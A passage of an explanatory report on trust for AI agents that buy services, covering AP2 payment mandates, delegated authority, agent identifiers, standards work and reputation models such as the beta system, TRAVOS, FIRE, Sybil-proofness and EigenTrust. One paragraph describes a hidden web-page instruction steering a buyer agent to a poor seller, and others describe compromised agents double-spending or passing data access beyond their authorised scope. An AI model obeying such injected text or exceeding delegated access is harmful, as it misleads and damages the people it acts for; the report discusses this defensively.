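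5. The company's payment provider checks the payment mandates and returns a payment token. The buyer agent sends this token to TidyRows with the checkout mandates.
6. TidyRows checks the checkout mandates and starts the payment. Its payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this checkout, and both return signed receipts.

In the last step, TidyRows must verify that the employee's signature is valid, that the key that signed the closed mandate is the one named in the open mandate, and that the hash matches the latest checkout TidyRows issued. It must also check that the purchase meets every limit, and treat any limit its software doesn't recognise as broken. If the instructions are too vague for TidyRows to be sure what the company wants, it can require the employee to come back and confirm.

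TidyRows also needs a reason to believe that the signature belongs to the employee, and AP2 supports two ways to provide one. An outside issuer, such as a bank, can give the employee a credential that works with many agents, or the agent's provider can sign on the employee's behalf. The second arrangement is simpler to build, but every seller then has to decide which agent providers it trusts.

All this works only if both sides support it. In the August 2026 version of the Universal Commerce Protocol, a standard for online shops and agents, the *AP2 Mandates* extension becomes active only when the business and the agent's platform have both declared support for it.

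### Authorised purchases can still be bad ones

A foolish purchase can pass every check, because a valid mandate proves only that the company authorised it. If the employee had approved three sellers, for example, a hidden instruction on a web page might steer the buyer agent to the worst of them, and the signatures, amount and payee would all still be in order. AP2's designers assume that nobody can currently prevent such manipulation, so they try to limit the damage.

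The employee's approval can also fail, because the buyer agent writes the text the employee reads. If the agent has misunderstood the job, it will describe the wrong one, and an employee who approves twenty mandates a day may not notice.

The standard limits cover the item, quantity, amount, payee and date, but not quality. Developers can define new kinds of limit, but the seller checks them before doing any work, so a limit on quality could at most require a promise, such as no more than ten duplicates. TidyRows could put that promise in the signed checkout, because AP2 does not specify what the checkout contains.

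A compromised buyer agent could also get around the $200 cap by using the same open mandate to sign two purchases in quick succession. AP2 forbids this and suggests that ordinary code should guard the agent's key, but it makes rejecting overlapping mandates optional for payment companies. A company that wants a hard limit should ask whether its payment provider enforces one.

The damage from a stolen key depends on whose key it is. A thief who steals the buyer agent's key and open mandate can spend only within the mandate's limits and only until the evening. The agent provider's signing key would let a thief write new mandates in the name of any of the provider's users, so AP2 requires providers to keep that key out of the agent's reach.

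The company learns almost nothing about TidyRows from mandates beyond a name and a web address. AP2 is designed to constrain agents whether or not they are trustworthy, and it relies on other standards to identify them.

### Passing authority down a chain

Agents will often hand part of a job to other agents. The current version of AP2 does not cover one shopping agent passing a mandate to another, although its documentation describes this as possible in principle.

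Suppose the buyer agent asks two specialist agents to look for a data cleaner and lets each spend up to $200. Neither has more authority than the buyer agent had, yet together they can spend $400. To prevent this, each agent in the chain must pass on no more authority than it received, and somebody must keep a running total. Signatures let a seller enforce the first rule by comparing each link in the chain with the one before it, but they can't enforce the second, because a seller that sees one purchase doesn't know about the other.

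Access to data can be passed on too far in the same way. The company might authorise only the buyer agent to read its customer database, but the buyer agent might pass that access to TidyRows to avoid exporting a file, and TidyRows might pass it to a subcontractor abroad. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026), a survey by Zhu, Li and colleagues, lists tasks that run beyond their authorised scope among the main risks of open agent networks. Cancelling authority is also harder in a long chain. If the company withdraws the buyer agent's access, the subcontractor's access should end too, but this happens only if the database checks the whole chain on each request.

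*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro, Hardjono and colleagues, 2025) presents a more general scheme that extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards behind most "sign in with" buttons, with three linked tokens. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a delegation token records what the user has allowed the agent to do. A service that receives these tokens can see whom the agent acts for and refuse anything outside its permissions, and investigators can later trace the agent's actions to the user.

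Another proposal is to turn permissions written in ordinary language into formal access rules. "Use the customer database but leave payment details alone" might become a rule that blocks three columns. This is safer than leaving the sentence in the agent's instructions, because the database enforces the rule even if someone has manipulated the agent. But the translation can go wrong. If staff have typed card numbers into the "notes" column, blocking the three obvious columns leaves those numbers exposed, so someone who knows the database has to check the rule.

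### IDs for AI systems

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt, Wills and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, and making information about that instance available to anyone who deals with it. The proposal focuses more on what people can find out about a system than on permission. The paper compares this to aviation, where an identifier picks out one particular Boeing 747 and also leads to information about other 747s.

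Such an ID could help people check a system's safety certifications, identify whom to investigate after an incident, or find out whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system. Chan and colleagues think IDs are most warranted where a system could have a large effect, for example by making financial transactions or contacting people. If TidyRows' agent had an ID and began leaking files, the company could ask the listed contact to stop that instance while others kept running.

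An agent instance may exist for only ten minutes, too short a time to build up a record. Its ID is useful to a buyer mainly because it leads to something that lasts longer, such as the operator. The information linked to the ID usually comes from whoever deployed the system, who can falsify it as easily as an agent card.

The table shows what each scheme establishes when everyone uses it as intended.

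| Scheme | Key or domain | Operator | Principal's authority | Configuration now running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed A2A card | Yes | Only as the seller's claim | No | Only as the seller's claim |
| Verifiable credential | Yes, if the agent proves it holds the key | Yes, if the issuer checked | Only if the credential grants it | As it was when the issuer looked |
| AP2 mandate | Yes, for the buyer agent | No | Yes, for one purchase or a set budget | No |
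| South and colleagues' tokens | Yes | Partly, through the agent's token | Yes | Only as stated |
| Chan and colleagues' IDs | Depends on how they are built | Yes, through a contact | No | Only as stated |

No scheme in the table proves which configuration is running, a gap that matters most once an agent has a record to protect.

### Where standards stood in late 2026

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) produces many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a draft to it, so the several drafts on agent identity on its website don't necessarily have its support. Sharif's framework is an individual draft that the IETF has not endorsed, and it is due to expire on 6 October 2026. *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), which would let agents reveal only selected parts of their cards, is also an individual draft. Its filename, *draft-nandakumar-agent-sd-jwt-02*, has an author's surname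 where drafts adopted by an IETF working group normally have "ietf".

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is also at an early stage. In February 2026, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, to seek comments on applying existing identity standards to agents.

The payments industry has moved faster. In April the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry body behind passkeys, set up a working group on authentication for agents and began work on agent payments. Google contributed AP2, and Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent, a framework it announced in March. According to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*, Verifiable Intent links a consumer's identity, instructions and purchase outcome in one tamper-resistant record.

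EMVCo, which maintains the specifications for chip cards, has drafted a shared service where payment companies could register and look up what a consumer has authorised. Finovate's *EMVCo Releases Framework for Card-Based Agentic Payments* reported that EMVCo took comments on the draft until 30 September. Adoption is voluntary. EMVCo may later add "Know Your Agent" features that identify the agent behind a payment. The name is modelled on "know your customer", the identity checks banks must carry out.

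Ant International, Mastercard and Visa announced their own Know Your Agent framework on 10 September. Reuters reported that it would help card networks, digital wallets and marketplaces recognise one another's trusted agents, while each kept its own approval process. The framework would also link each agent to a validated operator, according to The Next Web's *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on ID checks*. Vaughn complained in *Ant International, Visa, and Mastercard Agree on Agent Identity Standard* that the announcement came with no specifications, governance or timeline. Companies are releasing products without waiting for the standards. PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026) reported that Visa released a new version of its wallet for AI agents in November.

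Most of this work is about agents that buy, and it protects shops and card companies from unknown customers. The company has the reverse problem with TidyRows, because here the seller is unknown. Paying by card gives the buyer a little protection, since a seller that takes cards has usually passed some checks by its payment processor, but a seller that takes only stablecoins through x402 may have passed none.

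### Privacy and the power of issuers

Making an agent easier to trace also makes its principal easier to monitor. If a company's buyer agent uses the same identifier everywhere, sellers can combine their records to work out what the company is buying and perhaps what it is planning.

AP2 handles this partly by dividing the information. TidyRows learns what the agent may buy, but the spending cap goes to the payment companies, since a seller who knew the cap might raise its price to match. This protection is weaker if the seller processes its own payments, which AP2 allows. Agents also reveal only the limits that matter to the purchase. If the employee had approved three sellers, TidyRows would see its own entry and two hashes concealing the others. It could still count the hashes and learn that it has two competitors, so AP2 lets the trusted surface add decoy hashes.

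In a dispute, the checkout and payment records can be joined through a shared hash. This seems a good compromise, because little information circulates in normal use but a complete record is available if something goes wrong. However, someone must decide who may join the records, and AP2 leaves the rules for keeping and retrieving them to others. Controlling access matters even more for EMVCo's proposed service, because a shared store of purchases that people have authorised but not yet made would be valuable to advertisers and thieves. Consumers are already cautious about letting agents pay. In a survey cited by PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), 56% would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let one authorise payments.

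An organization that issues identities to agents can also refuse to issue them. According to the FIDO Alliance, members from Visa and Mastercard chair its payments group, and members from Amazon, Google and Okta co-chair its authentication group. These companies have the expertise, but some also sell agents or the payment services agents use. If sellers come to accept only agents from a short list of providers, they will refuse even a good agent from a small developer unless that developer is on the list.

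AP2's option of a credential held by the user reduces this danger because a seller doesn't need to know the agent's provider, but it gives more power to the banks or other bodies that issue the credentials. Hu and Rong recommend having many issuers so that none controls access. That would help excluded developers, but buyers would have more issuers to judge and more chances to accept a careless one. x402 instead lets an agent pay from a blockchain wallet that nobody issued, so no issuer can shut the agent out or identify who runs it.

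How much identification to require should depend on the purchase and on which side is asking. For a 5.5-cent address lookup, control of a key is probably enough. For the $200 job, TidyRows needs proof that somebody with authority approved the payment, but it doesn't need the employee's name. The company hiring TidyRows is handing over its customer list, so it has good reason to insist on the legal name of a business it could sue. An honest business gives up little privacy by providing that name.

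## Estimating reliability from past dealings

With TidyRows's legal name, the company knows whom to sue for bad work. To avoid bad work in the first place, its buyer agent also needs TidyRows's record on earlier jobs.

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, distinguish two functions of reputation. It informs buyers about a seller's past behavior, and it deters misconduct because sellers with bad records lose business. For example, eBay sellers with strong histories can charge more, and Uber can remove drivers whose ratings fall too low.

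A reputation can inform buyers and give sellers a reason to behave well, but it can do either without the other. An operator about to close its business has little reason to protect its agent's record, but the record is still evidence of how well the software cleans data. A new seller has no record for buyers to judge, yet the prospect of a bad first review may still keep it honest.

### When a reputation deters

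Deterrence works only if enough people hear about misconduct. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, studied this in a model where random pairs of players meet and one of them can help the other. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by c and raises the recipient's by b, which is larger. The two players will probably never meet again, so any reward for helping has to come from somebody else. Helping raises a player's score by one, and refusing lowers it by one. Some players help only those whose score is high enough.

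Let q be the probability that a player knows the other's score. Nowak and Sigmund show that cooperation can last only if

q > c/b

If helping takes 10 from the helper and gives the recipient 50, players must know each other's scores in more than one meeting in five. Roughly, a player who refuses to help keeps 10 now but risks losing 50 later, and the chance of that loss is the chance that the next player has heard about the refusal.

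Similar reasoning applies to sellers, although they are paid for their work, unlike Nowak and Sigmund's players. Suppose careful cleaning costs TidyRows $30 more than careless cleaning, and the next customer would bring in $100 of profit. Careless work is more profitable unless it has more than a 30% chance of driving that customer away. Jin and colleagues found that at least 95% of registered agents on BNB Smart Chain had no feedback, so the chance there is probably much lower for most sellers, unless the few agents with feedback do most of the business.

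The condition is necessary but not sufficient. When Nowak and Sigmund's simulations included occasional random changes of strategy, cooperation kept collapsing and recovering. Players who checked scores drove out those who never helped. Then players who helped everyone gradually replaced the checkers, which let the non-helpers back in. In a market where nearly every seller is honest, buyers could make the same mistake and stop checking records.

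### Early models of trust

Most computational models are about informing the buyer. Marsh (1994), in *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, produced a set of formulas that a programmer can build into an agent. In a later textbook chapter, *And so, to Calculations*, Marsh explains them with three kinds of trust. Basic trust is an agent's readiness to trust anyone. General trust is its trust in one particular party, and starts at the level of basic trust if the agent knows nothing about that party. Situational trust is trust in that party for a particular task:

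situational trust = utility × importance × general trust

The agent compares this with a cooperation threshold:

threshold = (perceived risk / perceived competence) × importance

Suppose the buyer agent puts the utility of the cleaned data at 0.8, its importance at 0.5 and its general trust in TidyRows at 0.9. Situational trust is then 0.36. If the perceived risk is 0.4 and TidyRows' perceived competence is 0.8, the threshold is 0.25, which is below 0.36, so the agent goes ahead. Importance multiplies both situational trust and the threshold, so in this version of the model it never changes the decision.

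Marsh leaves many choices to the designer. For example, a level-headed agent might set its general trust to the average of its past experiences with a seller, while an optimist might use the best one. He deliberately keeps the mathematics simple because people can't make much use of a trust model they don't understand. But a situational trust of 0.36 isn't a probability, so the buyer agent can't use it in the rule for the $200 job, and nobody could use a record of past jobs to check whether it was right.

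Castelfranchi and Falcone objected to reducing trust to a probability and proposed building it from several beliefs. The buyer must believe that the seller is competent, that it is willing, and that circumstances will let it succeed. Distinguishing these beliefs helps the buyer decide how to respond to a failure. If TidyRows failed because an address-lookup service was down, the buyer can try again tomorrow, but if it skipped the difficult records, the buyer needs a different seller or a better way of checking. However, the buyer often can't tell which happened because it can't see TidyRows do the work.

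### The beta reputation system

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, use standard statistics to turn a record into a probability. Suppose TidyRows has some fixed probability p of doing a job well. The buyer agent doesn't know p, so it begins by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A good outcome makes high values of p more plausible, and a bad outcome makes low values more plausible. After r good outcomes and s bad ones, the plausibility of each value is proportional to

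pʳ(1 − p)ˢ

This curve is called a beta distribution, and its average is

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

The buyer agent can use this average as its estimate. It is the success rate TidyRows would have if its record contained one extra good job and one extra bad one. Without these extra jobs, a seller whose only job was good would score a perfect 1.

The table applies the formula to the $200 job, where the buyer agent needs a probability above 0.77 to break even.

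| Good jobs | Bad jobs | Estimate | Average result of hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 2 | 0.86 | $25 gain |
| 3 | 0 | 0.80 | $8 gain |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | $70 loss |

The estimate of 0.50 for a seller with no record reflects a lack of evidence, and such a seller could still get work by charging less. The data would be worth $260, so the break-even probability is the price divided by 260, and at 0.50 the buyer agent should accept any price below $130. One good job raises the estimate to 0.67 and the highest acceptable price to $173. After three good jobs, the seller can charge the full $200.

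An outcome can be partly good and partly bad. If TidyRows removes the duplicates but damages a few addresses, the buyer might record 0.7 of a good job and 0.3 of a bad one. Reports from different buyers can be combined by adding up the good and bad totals. If one buyer reports six good jobs and one bad, and another reports twelve good and one bad, TidyRows has eighteen good and two bad. This works only if the reports are independent. If two marketplaces republish the same review, adding their reports counts it twice.

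Jøsang and Ismail also give less weight to reports from buyers with weak reputations. If a buyer has three good deals and no bad ones on record, its report of one good job counts as half a good job. A report from a buyer with no record counts for nothing, so a seller could cheat newcomers without damaging its score. The method also assumes that buyers with a reputation for honest dealing report accurately, but some people who pay promptly write unreliable reviews.

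### Equal estimates, unequal confidence

A seller with 39 good jobs and 9 bad ones has an estimate of 0.80, the same as a seller with three good jobs and no bad ones. If each then did a bad job, the first seller's estimate would fall only to 0.78, while the second's would fall to 0.67.

*TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006), a trust model for software agents, turns this difference into a measure of confidence. Like the beta system, it uses beta distributions. Confidence here is the probability that the seller's true success rate lies within a chosen distance of the estimate. With a distance of 0.1, confidence is about 93% for the seller with 48 jobs and 42% for the one with three.

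The length of a seller's record matters even to a buyer that cares only about its average result on a single job, because a long record makes the starting assumption matter less. Both sellers offer an average gain of $8, but that figure depends on the assumption that all success rates were equally likely at the start. If most sellers in a marketplace are careless, the buyer agent should start with a lower estimate, perhaps as if it had already seen one good job and two bad ones. The seller with 48 jobs would still pass, at 0.78, but the seller with three would drop to 0.67 and fail.

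An agent can also use its confidence to decide when to look for more evidence. In TRAVOS, an agent relies on its own experience if its confidence is above a set minimum and otherwise asks other buyers. This avoids gathering opinions about a seller the agent has already dealt with many times.

### Forgetting old results

Suppose TidyRows does twenty good jobs and then five bad ones. The formula gives 21/27, or 0.78, so the buyer agent would still hire it. Five bad jobs in a row are a clear warning, but the formula doesn't account for the order of the outcomes.

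Jøsang and Ismail deal with this by making old outcomes count for less. Whenever a new result arrives, the agent multiplies its existing totals of good and bad outcomes by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1, and then adds the new result. With a factor of 0.8, the latest job counts as 1, the one before it as 0.8, the one before that as 0.64, and so on. The five bad jobs then add up to 3.36 and the twenty good ones to only 1.62. The estimate is

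(1.62 + 1) / (1.62 + 3.36 + 2) ≈ 0.38

and the buyer agent refuses. It would in fact have refused after the first bad job, when the estimate was already down to 0.71. Without forgetting, it would have taken six bad jobs to push TidyRows below the threshold, at a cost to its customers of $1,200.

In *REGRET*, Sabater and Sierra simulated a trader who behaved well for 66 deals and then started to cheat. A score based on the latest 20 ratings fell quickly, while an average of all the ratings, the method Amazon Auctions used, fell much more slowly.

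However, forgetting also hurts honest sellers. Even a good seller occasionally does a bad job, and with a factor of 0.8 it would then need three good jobs in a row to get back above the threshold. If every buyer uses the same rule, the seller can get those jobs only by cutting its price. Forgetting also limits how high an estimate can go, because the total weight of past jobs levels off. With a factor of 0.8, a flawless seller never gets above 0.86. With any factor below about 0.57, no seller could reach 0.77, so the buyer agent would never hire anyone for the $200 job.

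The right forgetting factor depends on how quickly sellers change. Gradually discounting older dealings suits a seller that slowly becomes careless. It works less well if an operator replaces the model behind an agent overnight, because the score starts to fall only after somebody has paid for a bad job.

### Judging other buyers' reports

TRAVOS judges a witness by how accurate its earlier opinions were, regardless of its own reputation as a trader. Suppose a witness says that TidyRows does good work nine times in ten. The buyer agent checks its past jobs with sellers that this witness had rated between 0.8 and 1. If nine out of ten such jobs went well, TRAVOS estimates a probability of about 0.68 that the witness is accurate. It then moves the witness's opinion towards 0.50, the estimate for an unknown seller, so 0.90 becomes 0.77. If only four of the ten jobs went well, that probability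 is close to zero and the opinion has almost no effect.

A witness can't get around this by claiming a huge number of jobs, because TRAVOS greatly reduces such large totals unless the witness has proved very accurate. Teacy and colleagues give the example of an estimate of 0.66, based on about 800 outcomes. Without this reduction, adding a report of roughly 5,000 good and 5,000 bad outcomes would lower it to 0.51.

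The method also works when a witness is honest but sellers treat it differently from the buyer who receives its report. If TidyRows takes more care over large customers, a large customer's praise is a poor predictor of how TidyRows will treat a small shop, so TRAVOS discounts that praise as it would a lie.

Teacy and colleagues tested this on 101 simulated sellers, whose success rates ranged from 0 to 1. The buyer could ask 20 witnesses about them. They compared TRAVOS with an extended beta system that ignores opinions far from the majority. When some or all of the witnesses lied, TRAVOS's errors were never larger than the beta system's, and TRAVOS's errors shrank as the buyer gained experience with the witnesses. The beta system did slightly better when every witness was honest but inaccurate and the buyer had little experience with them. When all 20 witnesses lied, both methods did worse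 than a buyer that assumed a success rate of 0.50 for every seller.

The main drawback of TRAVOS is how much experience it needs. When half the witnesses lied, twenty past dealings with each witness were enough, but with only ten, the buyer was sometimes better off using just its own experience. A buyer agent that rarely meets the same witness twice would have trouble collecting even ten dealings with each one.

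### Reputation from groups and roles

Sabater and Sierra's model, ReGreT, can also use what buyers know about the group a seller belongs to. If TidyRows' agent is new but its operator runs five others, the buyer agent can base its first estimate on their records. It can also consult other agents in its own group, such as those belonging to the same company. The designer decides how much weight to give each source.

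Judging a new agent by its operator's reputation is sensible, and it gives the operator a reason to keep all its agents up to standard. An operator with a good reputation could still exploit this by releasing one poor agent, so the buyer agent should rely more on the new agent's own record as that record grows.

ReGreT also breaks a reputation into parts. In one of Sabater and Sierra's examples, being a good seller is 20% delivery time, 20% price and 60% product quality, with each part rated from −1 to 1. A seller with low prices, punctual delivery and poor products might get 0.9 for delivery, 0.9 for price and −0.2 for quality, for a total of 0.24. Another buyer could use the same ratings with different weights. A company that needs its customer list tonight might care more about delivery, while one about to print 10,000 letters would care mostly about correct addresses.

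### References from the seller

Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2004) present *FIRE*, which combines four sources of evidence, including the buying agent's own experience, which it evaluates using ReGreT's method. Role-based trust comes from rules that the agent's owner writes, such as expecting slightly lower quality than promised from an ordinary seller. The agent gathers witness reports by asking other agents it knows, which either answer or refer it to another agent. FIRE averages the sources, giving more weight to those that the owner considers important and those with more consistent evidence.

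The fourth source is certified reputation, or references that the seller supplies. After each job, TidyRows asks the customer for a signed rating, and it shows these ratings to new buyers. Even a new buyer with no contacts can use the references immediately. They would also fit well with the signed credentials that agents can already exchange.

TidyRows can leave out bad references. If half of its 30 jobs went well, the full record gives an estimate of 0.50, but if it shows only ten good references, the same formula gives 0.92. Huynh and colleagues accept that certified reputation probably overestimates a seller. A buyer could reduce the problem by finding out how many jobs the seller has done. For example, if the seller is paid through x402, the buyer could compare the number of references with the number of payments on the blockchain, although payments the seller made to itself would distort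 that count.

In Huynh and colleagues' simulation, 100 sellers of varying quality offered the same service. Buyers using FIRE gained about 40% more than buyers using Sporas, an earlier model that treated all ratings alike, and buyers who chose at random gained the least. Much of FIRE's advantage came from giving more weight to a buyer's own experience, because the quality a buyer received depended on its distance from the seller. All the agents reported honestly, so the simulation didn't test how well FIRE works when agents lie.

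### What these models take for granted

All of these models work only if sellers keep the same identity. Jøsang and Ismail assume that their system authenticates every agent and that no agent can change its identity. If TidyRows could return under a new name, its score would reset to 0.50, so a seller with a bad record could raise its score by changing its name.

Estimates from past dealings also need past behaviour to be a guide to future behaviour. ElSalamouny and colleagues (2009) say the basic beta model assumes a fixed probability of success, "invariantly in time". Hu and colleagues attribute that phrase to Jøsang and Ismail, which is a little unfair because their model includes forgetting, which gives older ratings less weight so that sellers can change. TRAVOS has no forgetting, and Teacy and colleagues admit that assuming constant behaviour is often unsafe. It is especially unsafe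 when an operator can replace an agent's model.

Buyers also need to agree on what counts as a good job. One customer may be happy with a file with ten duplicates left in it, while another gives the same file a bad rating. And somebody has to notice any failure, which is unlikely when a seller secretly copies a customer list.

### Small jobs and large ones

In 2001, *The Industry Standard* reported that three men had tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. The sale fell through after the buyer became suspicious. Jøsang and Ismail cite the case because two of the men had good ratings, which they had earned by praising each other and by making honest sales.

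An agent could do the same thing more cheaply. Suppose a seller correctly performs 1,000 address lookups at 5.5 cents each. It earns $55, and its estimated reliability rises to 0.999. It then takes $200 in advance to clean a database and disappears. Its record was accurate, but it came from jobs where cheating would have gained it almost nothing. Losing that record is also a small punishment if it only brings in more 5.5-cent lookups.

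Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to feedback from valuable transactions. If a $200 job counts as one, the 1,000 lookups together count as 0.275, and the seller's estimated reliability is only 0.56. The seller would need about $467 worth of good work, with no failures, to pass the 0.77 threshold. A buyer can also scale the weights to the job on offer, so that a seller hoping for a $2,000 job would need a record ten times as valuable. This makes fraud slower and more expensive but doesn't rule it out, since a patient seller may make a profit on the honest jobs too.

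The large job may also need different skills. Like Taddeo, Teacy and colleagues would judge a seller separately for each kind of job.

*Σ-Mem* (Feng, Yang and Poria, 2026) applies this idea to teams of language-model agents. A model that is reliable at mathematics may be unreliable at finding facts, so the system records how well each agent has done on similar questions and gradually gives older evidence less weight. It also tracks which agents tend to be right or wrong together, because agreement between agents with the same weaknesses is only weak evidence that an answer is right. On unfamiliar kinds of task, choosing an agent from these records alone, before seeing any answers, beat both majority voting and always using the best single agent. But the system learned from benchmarks that revealed the correct answers, and it did better the more of this feedback it received. A company buying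 data cleaning often lacks such feedback because it can't say for certain whether the work was right.

Separate records are also shorter. TidyRows may have done 200 jobs, only two of them involving German addresses. If both went well, its estimated reliability on German addresses is 0.75, just too low for the $200 job.

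## Preventing fake ratings and abandoned identities

Estimates of an agent's trustworthiness based on past dealings are only as reliable as the records behind them, and a dishonest operator can distort those records. The operator can drop a name with a bad record and return under a new one, which researchers call whitewashing. The operator can also mount a Sybil attack, in which one party uses many identities to gain influence, for example by registering twenty more agents and having them pose as satisfied customers.

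### One operator, many names

The designers of peer-to-peer networks faced this problem first. Some of these networks stored each file on several strangers' computers in case one failed or cheated, but this gives no protection if one person controls all of those computers. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* that without a central authority to vouch for identities, it is always possible for one person to pose as many, except under unrealistic conditions.

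Two unfamiliar agents can directly prove that they are separate only by doing something together that one of them couldn't do alone. For example, a marketplace might give every new agent a hard puzzle to solve within a minute. An attacker with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest member can solve 50 puzzles in that minute and obtain 50 identities. If the marketplace tests agents one after another, the attacker can obtain even more, without that limit, by reusing the same computer.

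Letting members vouch for newcomers doesn't prevent fake identities. If three members must vouch for each new agent, an attacker with three accepted identities can vouch for as many fakes as it likes. An attacker with only one ordinary computer can show a different name to each group of three honest members, as long as the groups test newcomers at different times. With 300 honest members, it could get 100 names accepted.

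To prevent fake identities, members would need nearly equal resources and would have to test every identity at the same time. Each identity would also need more members to vouch for it than there are dishonest members. Douceur considered these conditions impractical in any large system.

They are even less practical for AI agents. An operator can rent a great deal of computing power for one minute, and Hu and colleagues point out that agents are trivial to copy, replace and discard. A person with twenty fake accounts has to keep their stories consistent and can type in only one at a time, while an operator can run a thousand copies of an agent in parallel, each with its own key, payment history and writing style.

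Running many copies of an agent isn't evidence of fraud. A software company may operate buyer agents for a thousand shops, and their ratings would come from a thousand real customers. To distinguish this from fraud, a marketplace has to know who is behind the agents, so it again needs an authority to vouch for identities. This authority can be implicit. A network that identifies computers by their internet addresses relies on whoever allocates those addresses, and Douceur warned that a change in how they allocate them could undermine the network's security.

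### Why honest newcomers pay

Buyers can discourage whitewashing by treating every newcomer with suspicion. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes an online support group for parents of premature babies where a girl had invented a story. Members then agreed to provide information proving they were parents, and the atmosphere put off some newcomers.

Friedman and Resnick used a mathematical model to ask whether a community could avoid this problem. Players meet in random pairs, and each chooses to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. Everyone can see every name's full record, but players can take a new name for free. In each round, a fraction α of the players leave and the same number of new ones arrive.

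If names were permanent, players could cooperate with everyone except those who had just misbehaved, and nobody would gain by cheating. With free names, a player can cheat, collect the payoff of 2 and come back as a newcomer. The players could threaten to end all cooperation as soon as anyone cheats, but in a large population somebody will soon cheat by mistake or out of malice, and cooperation will collapse.

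It works better to make newcomers pay "dues". Newcomers cooperate with established players, who sometimes cheat them, and this happens often enough that starting again costs more than cheating gains. If a tenth of the players leave each round, established players have to cheat newcomers about 58% of the time. The average payoff per round is

1 − α / (2 − α)

which is about 0.95, compared with 1 if everyone cooperated. When a quarter of the players leave each round, it falls to about 0.86. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population with occasional mistakes, no other equilibrium does significantly better. Some distrust of newcomers is therefore an unavoidable cost of free names.

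The buyer agent's rule for the $200 job already makes new sellers pay dues, because a seller with no record has to discount its first three jobs by about $102 in total before it can charge the full price. An established seller has no reason to abandon its identity to save $30 through careless work. But a seller that takes the $200 and does nothing saves the whole cost of the job. If that cost is $150, the seller can pay the $102 again under a new name and still be better off. Buyers could prevent this by demanding larger discounts from newcomers, but honest newcomers would have to give them too.

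### Cheng and Friedman's impossibility result

Fake customers can raise a seller's score, while a new identity only resets it. The ratings in a marketplace form a network, with an arrow from each rater to each agent it has rated. A reputation function computes scores from this network. The function is symmetric if the scores depend only on the pattern of arrows and not on the agents' names. Averaging the ratings is symmetric, and so is PageRank, Google's original method of ranking web pages.

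A reputation function is Sybil-proof if an agent can't use fake identities to overtake somebody who ranked above it. Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric reputation function is Sybil-proof, except trivial ones that give everybody the same score.

In the proof, a low-ranked attacker creates a fake duplicate of every other agent in the marketplace and arranges the duplicates' ratings, and its own ratings of them, to mirror the real ones. The function depends only on the pattern of ratings, so it must give the attacker's duplicate of the best seller the same score as the best seller. The result still holds if each attacker can add only one identity, according to *Network Economics*, a set of lecture slides (Loiseau, 2016).

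The result applies only to symmetric reputation functions, so it doesn't rule out every useful reputation system. A function can avoid the problem by measuring trust from a particular starting point, such as the buyer. One method, max-flow, treats each rating as a pipe whose width is the amount of trust, and scores a seller by how much can flow to it from the buyer. If other agents' ratings let at most 5 units reach a cheat, then neither the cheat nor any of its fakes can score above 5, because all the trust has to come through the same pipes.

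The cheat can still improve its rank by lowering others' scores. Suppose the buyer rates the cheat 5 and TidyRows 3, and the cheat rates TidyRows 4. TidyRows scores 7 and the cheat scores 5. If the cheat withdraws its rating, TidyRows falls to 3 and the cheat comes first. Loiseau therefore lists max-flow as "value-sybilproof", because an attacker can't raise its own score, but not as "rank-sybilproof". *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) calls it both, but the attackers in its model only add fake identities and leave existing ratings in place.

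PathRank, which ranks sellers by the shortest chain of trust from the starting point, has both properties. A cheating seller can lengthen the chain to a rival only if it is part of that chain, and then it already ranks above the rival.

Even a function with both properties may still leave fake identities profitable. Stannat and colleagues consider the total that an attacker's identities could gain. Under max-flow, an attacker with a score of 5 can pass the full 5 on to each of a hundred fakes. If a score of 5 is enough to be hired, the attacker can take customers' money under a hundred more names.

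Starting from the buyer also means there is no single public score. Traupman, in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, calls full personalisation necessary for a Sybil-proof system. This is a problem for a new buyer agent, which has no past dealings to start from.

### EigenTrust with three agents

A new buyer can borrow somebody else's starting point. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, gave every member of a file-sharing network one global score, based on its history of uploads. Some of the trust always begins with a few "pre-trusted" members. The score of agent j is

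tⱼ = (1 − a) Σᵢ tᵢcᵢⱼ + apⱼ

Here cᵢⱼ is the share of agent i's trust that goes to agent j. To find it, the system subtracts the number of i's bad dealings with j from the number of good ones, counts any negative result as zero, and divides by the sum of i's results across all agents. The starting trust pⱼ is zero for agents that are not pre-trusted, and the parameter a sets the weight of the starting trust. An agent therefore scores well if agents with high scores have had good dealings with it.

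Take an auditor A, which is pre-trusted, and two sellers, B and C. A's good dealings outnumber its bad ones by 7 with B and by 3 with C, so A gives 70% of its trust to B and 30% to C. The sellers have each rated only A. With a = 0.2, the equations are

A = 0.8(B + C) + 0.2
B = 0.8 × 0.7 × A
C = 0.8 × 0.3 × A

and the scores come out at 0.56 for A, 0.31 for B and 0.13 for C. Now C registers some fake customers. It gives all its trust to them, and they give all theirs back to C.

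| Situation | A | B | C | C's fakes, in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
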